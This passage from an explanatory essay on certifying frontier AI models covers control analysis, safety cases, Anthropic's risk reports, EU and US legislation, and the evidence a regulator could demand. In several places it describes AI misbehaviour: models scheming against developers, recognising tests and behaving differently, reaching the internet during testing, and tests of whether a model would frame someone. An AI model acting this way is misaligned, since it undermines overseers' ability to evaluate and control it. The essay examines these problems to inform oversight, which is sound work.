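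The analogy works best for constraints outside the model. A model on a computer with no internet connection cannot reach a police website, whatever its weights contain. Before each test in the July incidents, a simple program could have tried to contact an outside address and warned the staff if it succeeded. STPA is good at identifying missing feedback like this, and engineers can add it without understanding the neural network. STPA helps less when the task requires open internet access, because the system must then distinguish harmful actions from useful ones and may need another AI model to do so.

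Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework could apply to AI far more capable than today's. They suggest it is still worth trying, because the analysis could show designers that no effective control structure is possible and that they should not build the system.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Since 2024, several research groups have proposed that developers write safety cases for "frontier" models, the most capable ones. Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe several arguments a developer could make in such a case, for example that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try.

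Each argument can be challenged. Incapability is the easiest to test, but developers can no longer argue it once models become capable enough. A developer could hardly claim that a model is incapable of cyberattacks if it has already broken into real systems. An argument from outside controls depends on the constraints and feedback just discussed. An argument from trust depends on tests of the model's behaviour, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

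A safety case also needs a convincing search for hazards. Mylius notes that some companies' published safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions, but that none describes a systematic method. Mylius also cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that justify high confidence, because it is hard to secure the models and to rule out "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers.

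Developers now publish documents that are partly similar. Anthropic releases a "system card" with each model, describing test results, and a risk report every three to six months. The trial version of the risk reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Reviewers inside the company and at METR, an independent evaluator, published their own assessments alongside the report.

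Anthropic (2025) is structured like a safety case, but its main claim is narrow. It excludes harm caused mainly by people who misuse the models, as well as milder faults such as flattery, so its conclusion does not establish that the models are safe in general.

Small differences in wording can also matter a lot. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its staff had tested the monitoring system by attacking only one key component, not the whole system. An outside reader could not have known this. Some of the report is also redacted, although Anthropic shows the redacted text to technical staff and some external reviewers and asks them whether the redactions are appropriate. The report differs from evidence submitted to a certifier because Anthropic still decides whether to release the model.

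### Laws and proposals in December 2026

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models through duties for developers and supervision after release, without requiring approval beforehand. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's code of practice lists loss of control among the risks and, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, defines it as people no longer being able to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model".

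The United States has no equivalent federal law. In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House agreement. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as continuing a system of self-regulation based on internal controls and independent audits. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. On that timetable, they will choose their auditors before the standards are due.

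Three bills in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before a model's release |
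| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, with tests before internal use as well as release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to traditional certification. But a law that applied only at release would not have covered the July incidents, which happened during testing. The SAFE AI Act would cover internal use and let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Its weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once.

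Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Anthropic's models went offline in June 2026 because of a dispute in which the administration threatened export controls, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A government can evidently stop a model without a certification law. But export controls don't set a safety standard for the developer to meet, and a formal process would at least specify what evidence to provide.

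Developers also want a say in the rules. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticises a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. He considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today.

### What evidence could an approving body ask for?

A regulator with the power to refuse approval could already demand a good deal:

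| Evidence | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by outside evaluators | How often the model misbehaves on those tasks | Its behaviour on other tasks, or when it does not seem to be in a test |
| Fake incidents planted in the logs | How many incidents of that kind the monitoring catches | Incidents of a kind that nobody thought to plant |
| Shutdown drills | How quickly staff can stop a deployment | Whether they would be willing to stop a profitable one |
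| Full risk reports and incident records | What the developer knows and how it responds | Incidents that the developer has not noticed |

Planted incidents are particularly useful because they let a regulator estimate how often monitoring misses an incident. If the monitoring catches all of 300 independent examples, the regulator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of incidents of that kind. Anthropic has set itself a similar but looser condition. It has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these", as quoted in Bot Mutiny.

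Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, describes tests of whether the model would do something extreme, such as framing someone for financial crimes. The model often wrote that it appeared to be in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in a real situation and did not report them in full.

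The measure of evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby use for safety cases shows how much this matters. Suppose that a safe model would pass the tests with probability 0.99, and that an unsafe one which recognised them would pass with probability 0.95:

(0.99 − 0.95) / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 0.02

If a model could recognise that it was being tested, a pass would be almost worthless as evidence of safety, however many similar tests it took. Evaluators can try to make the tests more realistic, but they would then need to show that the model had not recognised them. They could not conclude this just because the model never mentioned being tested.

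### Does requiring certification amount to a ban?

A law that requires the missing evidence will keep every new frontier model off the market if nobody can produce it. People would lose any benefits from those models in medicine or research, and developers in other countries might carry on anyway. A demanding process would also favour large companies that can afford the paperwork. These drawbacks would be hard to justify for a model used mostly to help people write emails.

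Supporters of certification reply that the burden of proof belongs with the developer, who chooses to create the risk, profits from it and holds most of the evidence. If a regulator had to prove that a model was dangerous, it would depend on transcripts that the company had trouble searching. The FAA can refuse to approve a new airliner without proving that it will crash. Supporters also argue that a system should be kept out of use if an analysis shows that it cannot be controlled.

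The reply is convincing about who should provide the evidence, but it doesn't settle how much they should provide. Aviation regulators require far less evidence for a minor failure condition than for a catastrophic one. An AI regulator could do the same, requiring little for drafting emails and a great deal for running a power grid. Certification would then effectively ban only dangerous uses that nobody could support with evidence.

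Certifying a model only for approved uses depends on the developer's ability to hold customers to those uses. A company that runs the model on its own computers can try to do this by monitoring requests and closing accounts. Once a company publishes the weights for anyone to download, it can do neither and cannot recall them, so the regulator would have to judge the model by the most dangerous use people are likely to find for it.
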